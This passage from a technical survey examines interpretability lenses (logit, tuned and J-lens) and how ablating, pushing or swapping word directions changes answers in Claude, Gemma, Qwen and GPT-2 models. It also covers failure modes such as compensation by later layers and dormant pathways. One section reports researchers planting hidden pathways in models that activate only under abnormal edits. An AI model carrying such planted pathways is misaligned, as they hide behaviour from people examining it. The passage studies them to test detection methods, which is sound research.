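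Some evidence supports the objection that the lens and the model would share sensitivities anyway. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found that the more closely a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder lined up with the unembedding, the more the next-token output changed when that direction was removed. The correlation was 0.375 on Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, and 0.264 on a set that the researchers trained themselves, with control values near zero.

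They argue that the directions that line up best tend to be the meaningful ones, so this isn't a flaw in the measurement. They recommend reporting results with and without a correction. The tuned lens and the model share an unembedding, so the same effect should push their influences in the same direction. A correlation of around 0.3 is too weak to explain the 0.89 by itself, and the evidence comes from a different method, but it would add to the effect of variance.

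Later work, especially the comparison of lenses by Gurnee and colleagues, more strongly supports the objection about skipping ahead. Barez and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens mainly shows what a model is likely to predict, and that its learned maps may hide intermediate steps. These findings don't contradict the 2023 results, because the toy translator passes both tests even though it skips ahead, and real translators could do the same.

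The most direct reuse is in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). They kept both of the original conditions, under the names magnitude correlation and direction similarity, but dropped the step-by-step search, which they describe as compute-intensive and unstable. Instead, they approximated the set of important directions with a single matrix decomposition that combines the translator's matrix with the covariance of the states.

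They used the two measures to compare the tuned lens with their own lens, the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens. To decode a state at the last token, the OCA lens keeps the model's later multi-layer perceptrons and replaces the output of each later attention layer with a constant, trained to change the final output as little as possible. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers, the OCA lens needs at most about 77,000 trained parameters to decode a given layer, while the tuned lens needs about 2.6 million.

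On GPT-2 models, the OCA lens scored significantly better on both measures at all layers. Li and Janson repeated the comparison with five kinds of edit, including random ones that didn't depend on the directions either lens relies on, and the result held each time. They suggest that a trained lens may go wrong by relying on directions that predict what attention will bring in later, which the model doesn't use in that way.

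This shows that the tuned lens leaves room for improvement on its own inventors' criteria. Li and Janson tested different models and asked which lens did better, so their result doesn't show that the 0.89 was wrong. The OCA lens does better partly because it runs the model's own later perceptrons, which brings it closer to being the rest of the model. In the toy example, it could apply the step that writes "red" and show the answer before the model has computed it. Its better scores mean that it better predicts how the output responds to edits, which doesn't make it a better guide to intermediate steps.

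Li and Janson also compared the lenses on a task where matching the output isn't the goal. They gave GPT-2 XL 2,000 examples from each of 15 text classification datasets, in prompts with either correct or deliberately wrong worked examples. They measured each lens's gain as the accuracy of its readout at the best layer minus the accuracy of the model's own output. The OCA lens had the larger gain on 12 of the 15 datasets with correct examples and on 11 with wrong ones. When the task was sorting Wikipedia articles by topic, the tuned lens gained 2.9 points and the OCA lens 18.0 with correct examples, and they gained 19.2 and 28.8 with wrong ones. Picking the best layer afterwards inflates both gains, but the difference between them suggests that the tuned lens was missing answers that the model's own perceptrons could recover from the same state.

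## Does changing a word's lens direction change the model's answer?

Editing a hidden state along a word's lens direction tests whether the model uses the word. If the model relies on "Texas" to name a state's capital, replacing the "Texas" direction with the "California" direction should change its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Apart from normalisation and the tuned lens's bias, a lens scores a word by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector, called the word's lens direction. For the logit lens, this vector is $u_w$, the word's row of the unembedding matrix. For the J-lens it is $J_\ell^\top u_w$, and for the tuned lens it is $A_\ell^\top u_w$.

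### Ablation, push and swap

An ablation removes the state's component along a word's direction. If $\hat v_w$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v_w)\,\hat v_w.$$

This sets the component to zero, whereas Belrose and colleagues set it to its average.

A push adds more of a word. Zahedi and colleagues scale the addition to the length of the state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v_w.$$

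With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the state itself.

A swap replaces an old word with a new one and leaves the rest of the state alone. Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_{\text{old}}\ \ v_{\text{new}}]$ and compute

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. These entries are coordinates, the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to reproducing $h$.

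Suppose the state has two dimensions, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the state is (2, 0.4). The coordinates must satisfy

$$c_{\text{spider}} + 0.6\,c_{\text{ant}} = 2, \qquad 0.8\,c_{\text{ant}} = 0.4,$$

so they are 1.7 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". The swap exchanges them, and the new state is

$$0.5\,(1, 0) + 1.7\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.52,\ 1.36).$$

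The dot product of the original state with "ant" is $2 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 1.52$, about three times the coordinate of 0.5. The remaining 1.02 comes from "spider", because the two directions overlap. A lens ranks words by their dot products, so "ant" could rank high in a readout mainly because "spider" is in the state. The coordinates correct for the overlap between these two directions, but not for overlap with other words' directions.

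Here is what each edit does to the same state:

| Edit | New state | Dot product with "spider" | Dot product with "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0.4) | 2 | 1.52 |
| Ablate "spider" | (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Ablate "ant" | (1.09, −0.82) | 1.09 | 0 |
| Push toward "ant", α = 1 | (3.22, 2.03) | 3.22 | 3.56 |
| Swap by coordinates | (1.52, 1.36) | 1.52 | 2 |
| Swap by dot product, strength 1 | (1.2, 2) | 1.2 | 2.32 |
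| Swap by dot product, strength 2 | (2.4, 3.6) | 2.4 | 4.32 |

Ablating "ant" removes almost half of the score for "spider", so an ablation can affect words that the researcher did not choose. The last two rows use the simpler formula of Zahedi and colleagues, which skips the pseudoinverse:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v_{\text{old}})\,\hat v_{\text{old}} + s\,|h\cdot\hat v_{\text{old}}|\,\hat v_{\text{new}}.$$

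Here $s$ is the strength. At strength 2, the score for "spider" rises, because the added "ant" direction overlaps with the "spider" direction. The score for "ant" rises much more, so the edit still favours the new word, but it doesn't remove the old one.

The swap by coordinates also simplifies to

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}})(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}).$$

If the two coordinates are nearly equal, the edit is nearly zero. This happens whenever the state contains little of either word, which is one reason swaps fail.

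### Swapping an unstated step in Claude

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", and the model answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to 6.

They also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write a line ending in "the coming fight". After a swap from "fight" to "light", the model wrote "morning" in place of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The edit changed a word that comes before the rhyme, so the planned rhyme must have influenced the words leading up to it. (They ran a similar swap of English words on a Chinese prompt, which belongs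 to the dispute over multilingual models.)

They then tested the swap on 50 two-step questions, replacing the original concept with a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded only if the replacement's answer became the model's top prediction, which happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An edit that merely disrupted the model would rarely put that particular answer first, so these rates are strong evidence that the swapped directions affect the answer. A swap could also succeed for other reasons, such as the "spider" direction partly encoding the answer "8" itself.

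In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked whether one edit works for different questions about the same thing. They swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. Across 16 question types covering countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did.

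The best predictor of success was how strongly the state pointed along the old word's lens direction before the edit. This is expected from the simplified swap formula, in which a weakly present word gives a small edit. In the failed trials, the model usually kept its original answer while the new answer moved up the list, which also suggests the edit was too small.

### Comparing lenses by their effect on the output

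Gurnee and colleagues used ablations and swaps to compare the three lenses on prompts with known intermediate concepts. On multi-step questions, ablating the concept's J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much (measured by KL divergence) as ablating its logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also produced the intended answer substantially more often on all three Claude models.

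The swap result is more convincing than the ablation result. The ablation score measures only how much the output changed, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how far each edit moved the state. If Claude's states have larger components along J-lens directions, ablating those directions removes more, which could explain part of the difference. A swap has to produce one particular answer, so a larger edit in an unhelpful direction would not score better.

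An ablation is also more informative when the researcher predicts the resulting answer in advance. Davide and Collovà (2026) did this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* with Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. They put false statements about 25 facts into prompts, using five framings. They then tested 25 cases in which the model accepted the falsehood even though the J-lens still ranked the true answer highly in the later middle layers. Removing the false word's lens direction at those layers restored the correct answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction restored it in none.

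The zero for the true word is weak evidence, because removing that word's direction was unlikely to restore the true answer. The zeros for the random direction and the unrelated word are better controls, and two blind annotators checked the answers. But the sample is small. Removing a word's direction in the late layers also makes the model less likely to say that word, so the model may have given its next candidate instead. Even then, the true answer would have been the next candidate in the 11 cases.

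Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe on 640 factual prompts to recognise the truth. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 of 32, but ablating its direction restored none of the answers.

### How much of a concept lies along lens directions?

A successful swap shows that a lens direction affects the answer, but the model may also represent the same concept along other directions that matter just as much. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the state just before Claude responds to a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector as a sum of 16 J-lens directions with non-negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part of a concept vector accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance.

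One experiment tested the two parts in a task where Claude thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Each swap replaced the chosen item with another, and counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five predictions.

| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

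They then repeated the swap of the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in all layers, and the success rate fell from 5% to zero. They conclude that the remainder had an effect only because later layers used it to write the concept back into the J-space.

The task favours the J-space, because the J-lens is built from a state's effects on the model's output and the task is to output a word. Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled every edit to the same length, although in the original concept vectors the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part ($\sqrt{93.5/6.5} \approx 3.8$). The figures therefore show how much effect each direction has for a given length, not how much each part contributes in an unedited model.

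A second experiment avoids the first of these problems because the concept is never stated. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for each concept by averaging the states from other prompts that implied it without stating it, then subtracting the average over all the concepts. Intervening with the J-space part of these vectors, which typically held 10–15% of their variance, changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials, compared with 60% for raw J-lens directions. The rest of each vector did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed.

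So most of the effect goes through a small part of the representation, even in reasoning that the model doesn't put into words. But the remainder's 28% is too large to ignore. A model can reach the swapped answer through directions outside the J-space, even if later layers then convert them into J-space directions.

### Pushes and swaps in Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues edited Gemma one cell at a time, where a cell is the hidden state at one layer and one token. They measured the largest effect any edit to a cell could have. Each prompt gave five worked examples and then a new item, such as "France", which the model completes with "Paris". The four tasks were naming capitals, naming the company behind a product, giving antonyms and translating English into French.

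To make the model answer "Tokyo", a researcher can push the last token's cell towards "Tokyo", or swap "France" for "Japan" at the "France" token and leave the later layers to compute the capital. The ceiling for the swap is the result of replacing the whole "France" cell with the matching cell, at the same layer, from the same prompt about Japan. The table gives the first layer (of 34) from which a push succeeded on at least 90% of items, and the success rates of the J-lens swap at its best layer and of replacing the whole cell.

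| Task | Logit lens push | J-lens push | J-lens swap | Copying the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | from layer 7 | from layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | from layer 6 | from layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Antonym | from layer 7 | from layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | from layer 8 | from layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

Logit lens directions are much better for setting the model's output, while J-lens directions are better for changing a fact that the model reasons from. The J-lens fact swaps worked best at layers 20 and 21, where the same swaps along logit lens directions succeeded only 2% of the time for capitals and 16% for companies.

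In the controls, random pushes worked on at most 4% of items at any layer, and a random edit of the same size as the J-lens swap worked on at most 1%. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results could inflate the swap rates, so Zahedi and colleagues also chose it on half of the pairs and scored the other half. This changed the rates by at most five points. In a small pilot on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, capital swaps also succeeded more often along J-lens directions (90%) than along logit lens directions (23%).

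The J-lens swap changes a cell by only 1–5% of its length, while the pushes add a vector as long as the cell. This small change probably explains part of the gap between the swap and the copy. On a separate set of 20 pairs per task, the swap's success rate was 79% of the copy's at the same layer for capitals and 62% for companies. When the swap failed, the model kept its original answer.

### Why the best direction depends on the edit

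It is surprising that the J-lens is so poor at pushing. A small change $\delta$ to a state changes the average score of word $w$ by

$$u_w^\top J_\ell\,\delta = (J_\ell^\top u_w)\cdot\delta,$$

so among all small changes of the same length, the J-lens direction should raise the word's score the most on average.

But that average includes effects on later positions, and the last token has no later positions. An edit there can reach the output only through the remaining layers at that token. The most direct path is the residual stream, which carries an added vector to the final layer almost unchanged, and the logit lens direction is already in the form that the unembedding scores.

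A word's J-lens direction differs from its output direction. In Gemma, the average cosine similarity between the two is 0.06 at layer 8, so only about 6% of a J-lens push at that layer lies along the word's output direction. The similarity rises to 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33, which fits the finding that J-lens pushes start to work between layers 22 and 30. A push as long as the state is also far too large for a derivative to describe accurately.

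Adding the logit lens direction for "Japan" at the "France" token makes the model more likely to say "Japan" immediately afterwards, which doesn't help it work out a capital at later tokens. Attention has to carry the country to the last token, and the J-lens direction better approximates what attention reads because its average includes effects on later positions. Zahedi and colleagues describe the J-lens direction as what later layers usually turn into the word, and so as an input to reasoning.

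Bhalla and colleagues had found that logit lens edits were good at making models mention a topic, which is also a way of setting the output. But the gap between the lenses may vary by model. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between J-lens and logit lens directions in Claude reaches around 0.7 by 58% of the way through the layers, compared with about 0.3 at a similar depth in Gemma.

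Probe directions also differ in how much they change the model's answer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions. The direction that separated the cases best raised the steering score from 0.132 to only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separate probes' directions raised the score to 0.530. Stronger edits don't always help. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) pushed states along probe directions in models of different sizes and at different points in training, and some pushes had no effect at any tested strength.

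### Readable at two tokens, used at one

The effect of an edit can depend on the token where it is made. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the J-lens gives "Texas" at both "Dallas" and the last token, "is", but swapping the "Texas" direction redirects the answer only when the swap is made at "Dallas".

Zahedi and colleagues found the same thing with cities outside the United States. Swapping the country at the city's token at layer 18 produced the new country's capital for 98% of pairs, while swapping it at the last token worked for at most 22%. All of these swaps used strength 4. At the city's token, the logit lens direction worked for 38% of American pairs and 25% of non-American pairs.

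They also swapped the city, for example "Dallas" for "Oakland", along J-lens directions. This changed the answer to the new capital for 65% of American pairs and 85% of the others, less often than swapping the state or country at the same token. So the city's name, the top word in the cell, affects the answer less than the state or country, which ranks below it.

To see when the information moves between tokens, they copied one cell at a time from the same question about Oakland. Copying the city token's cell changed the answer at layers up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the last token's cell did the opposite. They call the layer where this switch happens the "handoff". In the simpler prompts about capitals, the handoff came earlier, at about layer 22.

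After the handoff, "Texas" is still readable at the last token, and the cell as a whole determines the answer. But swapping "Texas" for "California" there makes the model answer the Dallas question with "California" instead of that state's capital, which suggests that the edit just pushes the model to say the new word. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the "Texas" at the city's token.

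That is probably right, but the experiment can't show why the other "Texas" isn't used. The layers that look up a state's capital may already have run by the time the word becomes readable at the last token.

The non-American questions also show that a lens grid can give the wrong idea of how the model reaches its answer. For 77% of them, the J-lens shows the capital at the last token at the same layer as the country or earlier, as it would if the model had memorised a direct link from the city to the capital. But the swaps suggest that the model uses the country, or at least does so when a strong edit supplies a new one.

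The Claude experiments can't locate information in this way because their two-step swaps change every position at once. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which repeated Anthropic's tests on models that reuse their layers in a loop, points out that the lens itself has no information about position because its Jacobian is averaged over positions. The researcher chooses the position when reading or editing. Swapping the word at every position therefore tests whether the model uses it anywhere in the prompt, while swapping it at a single cell tests whether the model uses it at that token and layer.

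### What a failed swap shows

A failed swap at one cell has several possible causes, and copying the whole cell helps to separate them. These are four cases from Gemma:

| Cell | J-lens swap | Copying the cell | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country at its own token, before the handoff | works | works | the model uses what lies along the direction |
| Word to be turned into its antonym, at its own token | fails | works | the lens direction doesn't match the model's representation |
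| State at the last token, after the handoff | fails | works | the cell matters, but the model doesn't reason from the state's name there |
| Country at its own token, after the handoff | fails | fails | later tokens have already read the country |

Copying separates the last case from the others, but the antonym and last-token cases give the same pattern. They differ in the readout. The J-lens shows "Texas" at the last token, but for antonyms and translation it does not show the word at the word's own token until late in the network.

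Zahedi and colleagues checked this by comparing the swap with the copy. In capital questions, the J-lens readout reflects the change that a copy makes. At layer 12, the new country is among the five words that the copy raises most in 65% of pairs. In antonym questions the new word ranks about 1,100th, and in translation about 2,100th, below formatting symbols. Across pairs, the worse the J-lens ranked the old word at its own token, the less the swap's change resembled the copy's (Spearman correlation −0.62).

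The swap worked for one of 100 antonym pairs, at strength 4. Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens gave formatting symbols for both words, and by layer 21 the model had already copied the word's information to later tokens. For "comfortable", the J-lens first ranked the word in its top five at layer 23, after this copying, so the swap could not work at any layer.

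This suggests that if the lens doesn't show a word in its own cell, a swap there tests very little, and a failed swap shouldn't count as evidence that the model ignores the word. This is only a first check, because the lens also has to show the word before the handoff.

Some concepts have no lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues tested J-lens swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of which involved words of more than one token, and the swaps worked much less often on those 59. For example, Claude answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" didn't change the answer, but swapping the full names "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" along template lens directions changed it to "German".

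The results for number words in the Claude tests are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or that its representations of them may not line up with the lens directions for the number tokens. The tests have no ceiling for comparison, such as the effect of copying the whole cell, so the failures fit either explanation.

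Whether an ablation changes the answer can also depend on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip that could only be to France, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the late middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in earlier layers barely affected the first task, but in the second it made the model wrongly name France about five times as often. Ablating another concept from the same category by the same amount increased these mistakes much less. Testing only the first task would have suggested that the model doesn't use "France" at the earlier layers.

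## When do ablations and swaps mislead?

An ablation or swap gives the later layers a state that the model did not compute. Conclusions from these edits assume that the later layers treat this state as they would a normal one, and that the edit changed the intended concept and little else. If either assumption fails, the conclusion about whether the model uses a word can be wrong in either direction.

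### States the model would never produce

An edit can create an abnormal state even when every number in it comes from the model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose the normal states for some class fill a disc with radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One state lies at the right edge, $c + (r, 0)$, and another at the top, $c + (0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the right-edge state with the second coordinate of the top state gives $c + (r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each coordinate came from a normal state. The paper also examines three common kinds of edit in real models, all of which produced states that diverged measurably from normal ones.

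The replacement value in an ablation matters for the same reason. Suppose a component is 10 when a sentence's subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and both are equally common. Replacing it with the average gives 5, a value the model never produces. Resampling from another text gives a normal value, 0 or 10, but half the time this is the value that was already there, so the measured effect is about half that of a real change. Resampling can also create an abnormal combination of values, as in the disc.

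Setting a lens component to zero can also mislead, because lens directions overlap. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, a state made only of "spider", (2, 0), still has a dot product of 1.2 with the "ant" direction. Ablating "ant" changes the state to (1.28, −0.96), which lowers the "spider" score by 36% and adds a component along the second axis.

Many abnormal states do no harm. If a change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, then $W$ gives the same result with or without $v$. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on what the researcher claims. An abnormal state weakens the claim that a vector can change the answer less than it weakens the claim that the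 model normally uses that vector.

The usual control is a random edit of equal size, which Zahedi and colleagues used to rule out that any edit as large as their J-lens swaps would have the same effect. But this control is weak, because a meaningful edit may disturb the model much more than a random one of the same length. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes how models barely respond to small changes in a state, a property called an activation plateau. How far a state can move before the output reacts depends on the direction. On one measure, the most responsive directions tested had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive.

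Better controls match the edit in kind as well as size:

- An unrelated word's lens direction tests whether any word would do.
- The average difference between randomly paired normal states, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use, varies in the same way as real states but corresponds to no concept.
- An edit chosen to change the output by the same amount tests whether disturbance alone explains the result.

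Davide and Collovà ran a control similar to the last of these. Removing the true word's direction from Minerva-7B disturbed the output as much as removing the false word's, but it corrected no answers, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the corrections they found. Removing the false word's direction also made the response worse in 3 of the 25 cases. The result may not hold for other kinds of prompt, because 18 of the 25 prompts used the same framing.

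### Later layers can compensate for an ablation

An ablation that doesn't change the output is weak evidence that the model ignores a word, because later layers may replace what the researcher removed. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads and found that this compensation is usually partial and varies a lot between prompts.

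Part of the repair needs no backup mechanism, because the final normalisation rescales the state. Suppose a state has a component of 3 towards the answer and a perpendicular remainder of length 4. Its total length is 5, so the normalised answer score is 0.6. An ablation that removes 2 of the 3 would lower the score to 0.2 at the old scale, but it also shortens the state to $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, so the score falls only to 0.24. The measured drop is about 11% smaller than it would be at the old scale.

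Lens ablations are especially vulnerable to repair by later layers because a lens direction carries only part of a concept. In the swap experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, later layers used the rest of a concept's representation to write it back into the J-space, and the same process could restore a word after an ablation. Holding the relevant J-lens coordinates fixed prevents this. Ablating a direction across many layers has a similar purpose, but it moves more states away from normal and makes it harder to tell which layer mattered.

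Nanda and his team studied Qwen 3.6 27B on ambiguous sentences, where the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?". Ablating these tokens' directions had little effect, but subtracting them more strongly (negative steering) made the model less likely to recognise a pun, continue a rhyme or respond to a request for wordplay. Steering at any single position had no effect. A researcher who had tried only the ablation, or only one position, would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use these directions.

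The positive result is preliminary. The team used two prompts per category, chosen because the tokens were prominent, and Nanda says it is difficult to rule out that the steering broke the model. He expects ablations to remove only a fraction of a concept, since a J-lens direction only approximates it, and stronger subtraction also amplifies the error in the direction. The failed ablation could have removed only part of the concept, or later layers could have restored it. In either case, the model could still be using the tokens. Rerunning the lens on later layers after an ablation would help distinguish these explanations, because a restored word should reappear in the readout.

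### A swap can succeed through a dormant pathway

Successful edits can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching part of a state can produce the expected answer through a dormant pathway, a direction along which states don't vary between inputs but where a change would affect later layers.

Consider a model that chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Its state has three coordinates. Coordinate $a$ records the subject's number, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate $b$ is always 0. Coordinate $c$ also records the number, and the model uses it. The score for the plural verb minus the score for the singular is $c + 4b$. A singular sentence gives $(-1, 0, -1)$ and a plural one gives $(1, 0, 1)$. A researcher now patches the singular state with the plural state's component along one direction:

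| Direction patched | New state $(a, b, c)$ | Score | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | singular |
| $a$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | singular |
| $b$ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | singular |
| Halfway between $a$ and $b$ | (0, 1, −1) | 3 | plural |
| $c$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | plural |
| The derivative of the score, (0, 4, 1) | (−1, 0.47, −0.88) | 1 | plural |

Swapping along $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't flip the answer. Swapping along the direction between them does, because it carries the difference in $a$ over to $b$, which no normal sentence changes. A method that searches for a direction that flips the answer may well choose this one.

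The last row concerns the J-lens, which builds its directions from derivatives. A derivative measures how strongly later layers would respond to a change in the state, whether or not the state ever changes that way. Patching along the J-lens direction gives exactly the same score as a real plural sentence, yet 16/17 of the effect passes through $b$. So a J-lens direction could, in principle, give the right answer by the wrong route. If the dormant route were behind a ReLU that stays off on all normal text, its derivative would be zero and the J-lens would leave it out.

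Wu and co-authors replied that even intuitive, desirable explanations can qualify as illusions under Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The dispute is partly about definitions and partly about how often dormant pathways matter, and experiments can test the second question.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". Each pathway responds only when a later state exceeds the highest value any test prompt produces, so it stays inactive until an edit activates it. Switching the pathways off shows whether a successful edit depended on them.

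They first tried to detect these false successes by measuring how far the edited state was from normal ones. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model (areas under the ROC curve of 0.21 to 0.46), because the false successes tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine successes were. Checking that an edited state looks normal is therefore a poor way to guard against false successes.

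Liu and Chen's test on the later layers did better. They reran each edit while keeping every later multi-layer perceptron unit within its range on normal prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test identified false successes well (scores of 0.82 to 1.00) when single units left their normal range. When only the combination of units was abnormal, scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version recovered some of the loss, but no version worked reliably.

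Training the patching direction made the problem much worse. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it gives the intended answer. When the researchers used DAS on models whose planted pathways affected single units, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways.

The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. The first possible cases appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where they made up about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the main directions of variation and applied it at the last token. The test can miss abnormal combinations, so these figures may be too low.

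Liu and Chen did not test lens swaps. A swap along a lens direction is less likely to mislead than one along a DAS direction because the lens direction is not trained to flip the answer on the task. Researchers often raise the edit strength when a swap fails, which makes a misleading result more likely.

### Is a swap of France a disguised swap of Paris?

Lens directions for related words may overlap in a way that makes a swap of the intermediate concept work as a swap of the answer. Nanda considers this objection using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". It comes in two forms:

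- The directions for France and Paris may simply be similar, so that a France edit is an approximate Paris edit.
- Both words may share a general "Frenchness" component. The model could then work out from "champagne" that the answer is something French, work out separately that it should be a capital, and add the two together. It would reach Paris without a step in which it identifies the country.

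The second form has an exact consequence for swaps. Suppose the word directions are sums of a place and a type:

$$\begin{aligned} v_{\text{France}} &= f + n, & v_{\text{Paris}} &= f + k,\\ v_{\text{China}} &= g + n, & v_{\text{Beijing}} &= g + k, \end{aligned}$$

where $f$ and $g$ stand for Frenchness and Chineseness, $n$ for "is a country" and $k$ for "is a capital". If the unembedding has this structure, the J-lens directions inherit it, because the lens multiplies every word's row by the same matrix. When the two directions in a coordinate swap have equal length, the formula from the previous section simplifies to

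$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{d\cdot h}{\|d\|^2}\,d, \qquad d = v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}.$$

The edit depends only on the difference $d$, which is $g - f$ for both pairs, so swapping France for China is the same edit as swapping Paris for Beijing. Either swap changes the state $f + k$ ("Paris") to $g + k$ ("Beijing").

This also explains how one France-to-China swap could change the answers about a country's capital, language and continent even if the model takes no intermediate step. If the model combines Frenchness with whatever the question asks for, swapping the country changes all three answers. Those results are evidence against the narrow claim that "France" contains "Paris", but not against the broader one.

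If swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer are the same edit, they should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying both swaps over different ranges of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, and they conclude that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive because, if both swaps worked through shared Frenchness, they should have been about equally effective in the middle layers. However, the comparison uses only successful trials, which could favour the intermediate if the researchers selected trials in which its swap worked.

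In Qwen 3.6 27B, by contrast, Nanda reports that the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at, but that swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate" on his team's full set of multi-step questions. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included linearly related pairs such as France and Paris. The overlap objection may therefore hold for these questions, and a successful swap on them is little evidence that Qwen identifies the country first.

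Most of this problem can be avoided with questions where the intermediate has no fixed association with the answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to decide whether to repeat or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping "repeat" and "switch" changed the choice from A to B and from B to A. Because "switch" leads to B only when the last choice was A, overlap between the directions for "switch" and "B" is unlikely to explain the result. A history ending in B would test this further, since the same swap should then have the opposite effect on the letter.

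### Do J-lens directions match the model's own features?

The hazards above would matter less if J-lens directions matched the directions in which the model stores concepts, often called features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim developed a test of whether a model treats a direction as a feature. Many researchers think models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts interfere slightly with one another. A model that computes with these concepts should suppress small disturbances that mix features but remain sensitive to single features.

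The researchers rotate a hidden state towards a direction, keeping its length fixed, and record how far it must turn before a late layer changes by more than a set threshold. They do this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. Let $x$ and $y$ be the push along each direction, as fractions of what that direction needs by itself. The threshold is then reached on the curve

$$x^p + y^p = 1,$$

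and the researchers fit $p$. If the model responds only to the overall size of a change, $p$ is 2 and a mixture takes effect as easily as a pure direction. If the model favours the pure directions, $p$ is higher, and an equal mixture needs $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the push. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B at an early layer, with the extra push that each median implies:

| Directions | Median $p$ | Extra push for an equal mixture |
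|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Main directions of variation | 1.97 | −0.5% |
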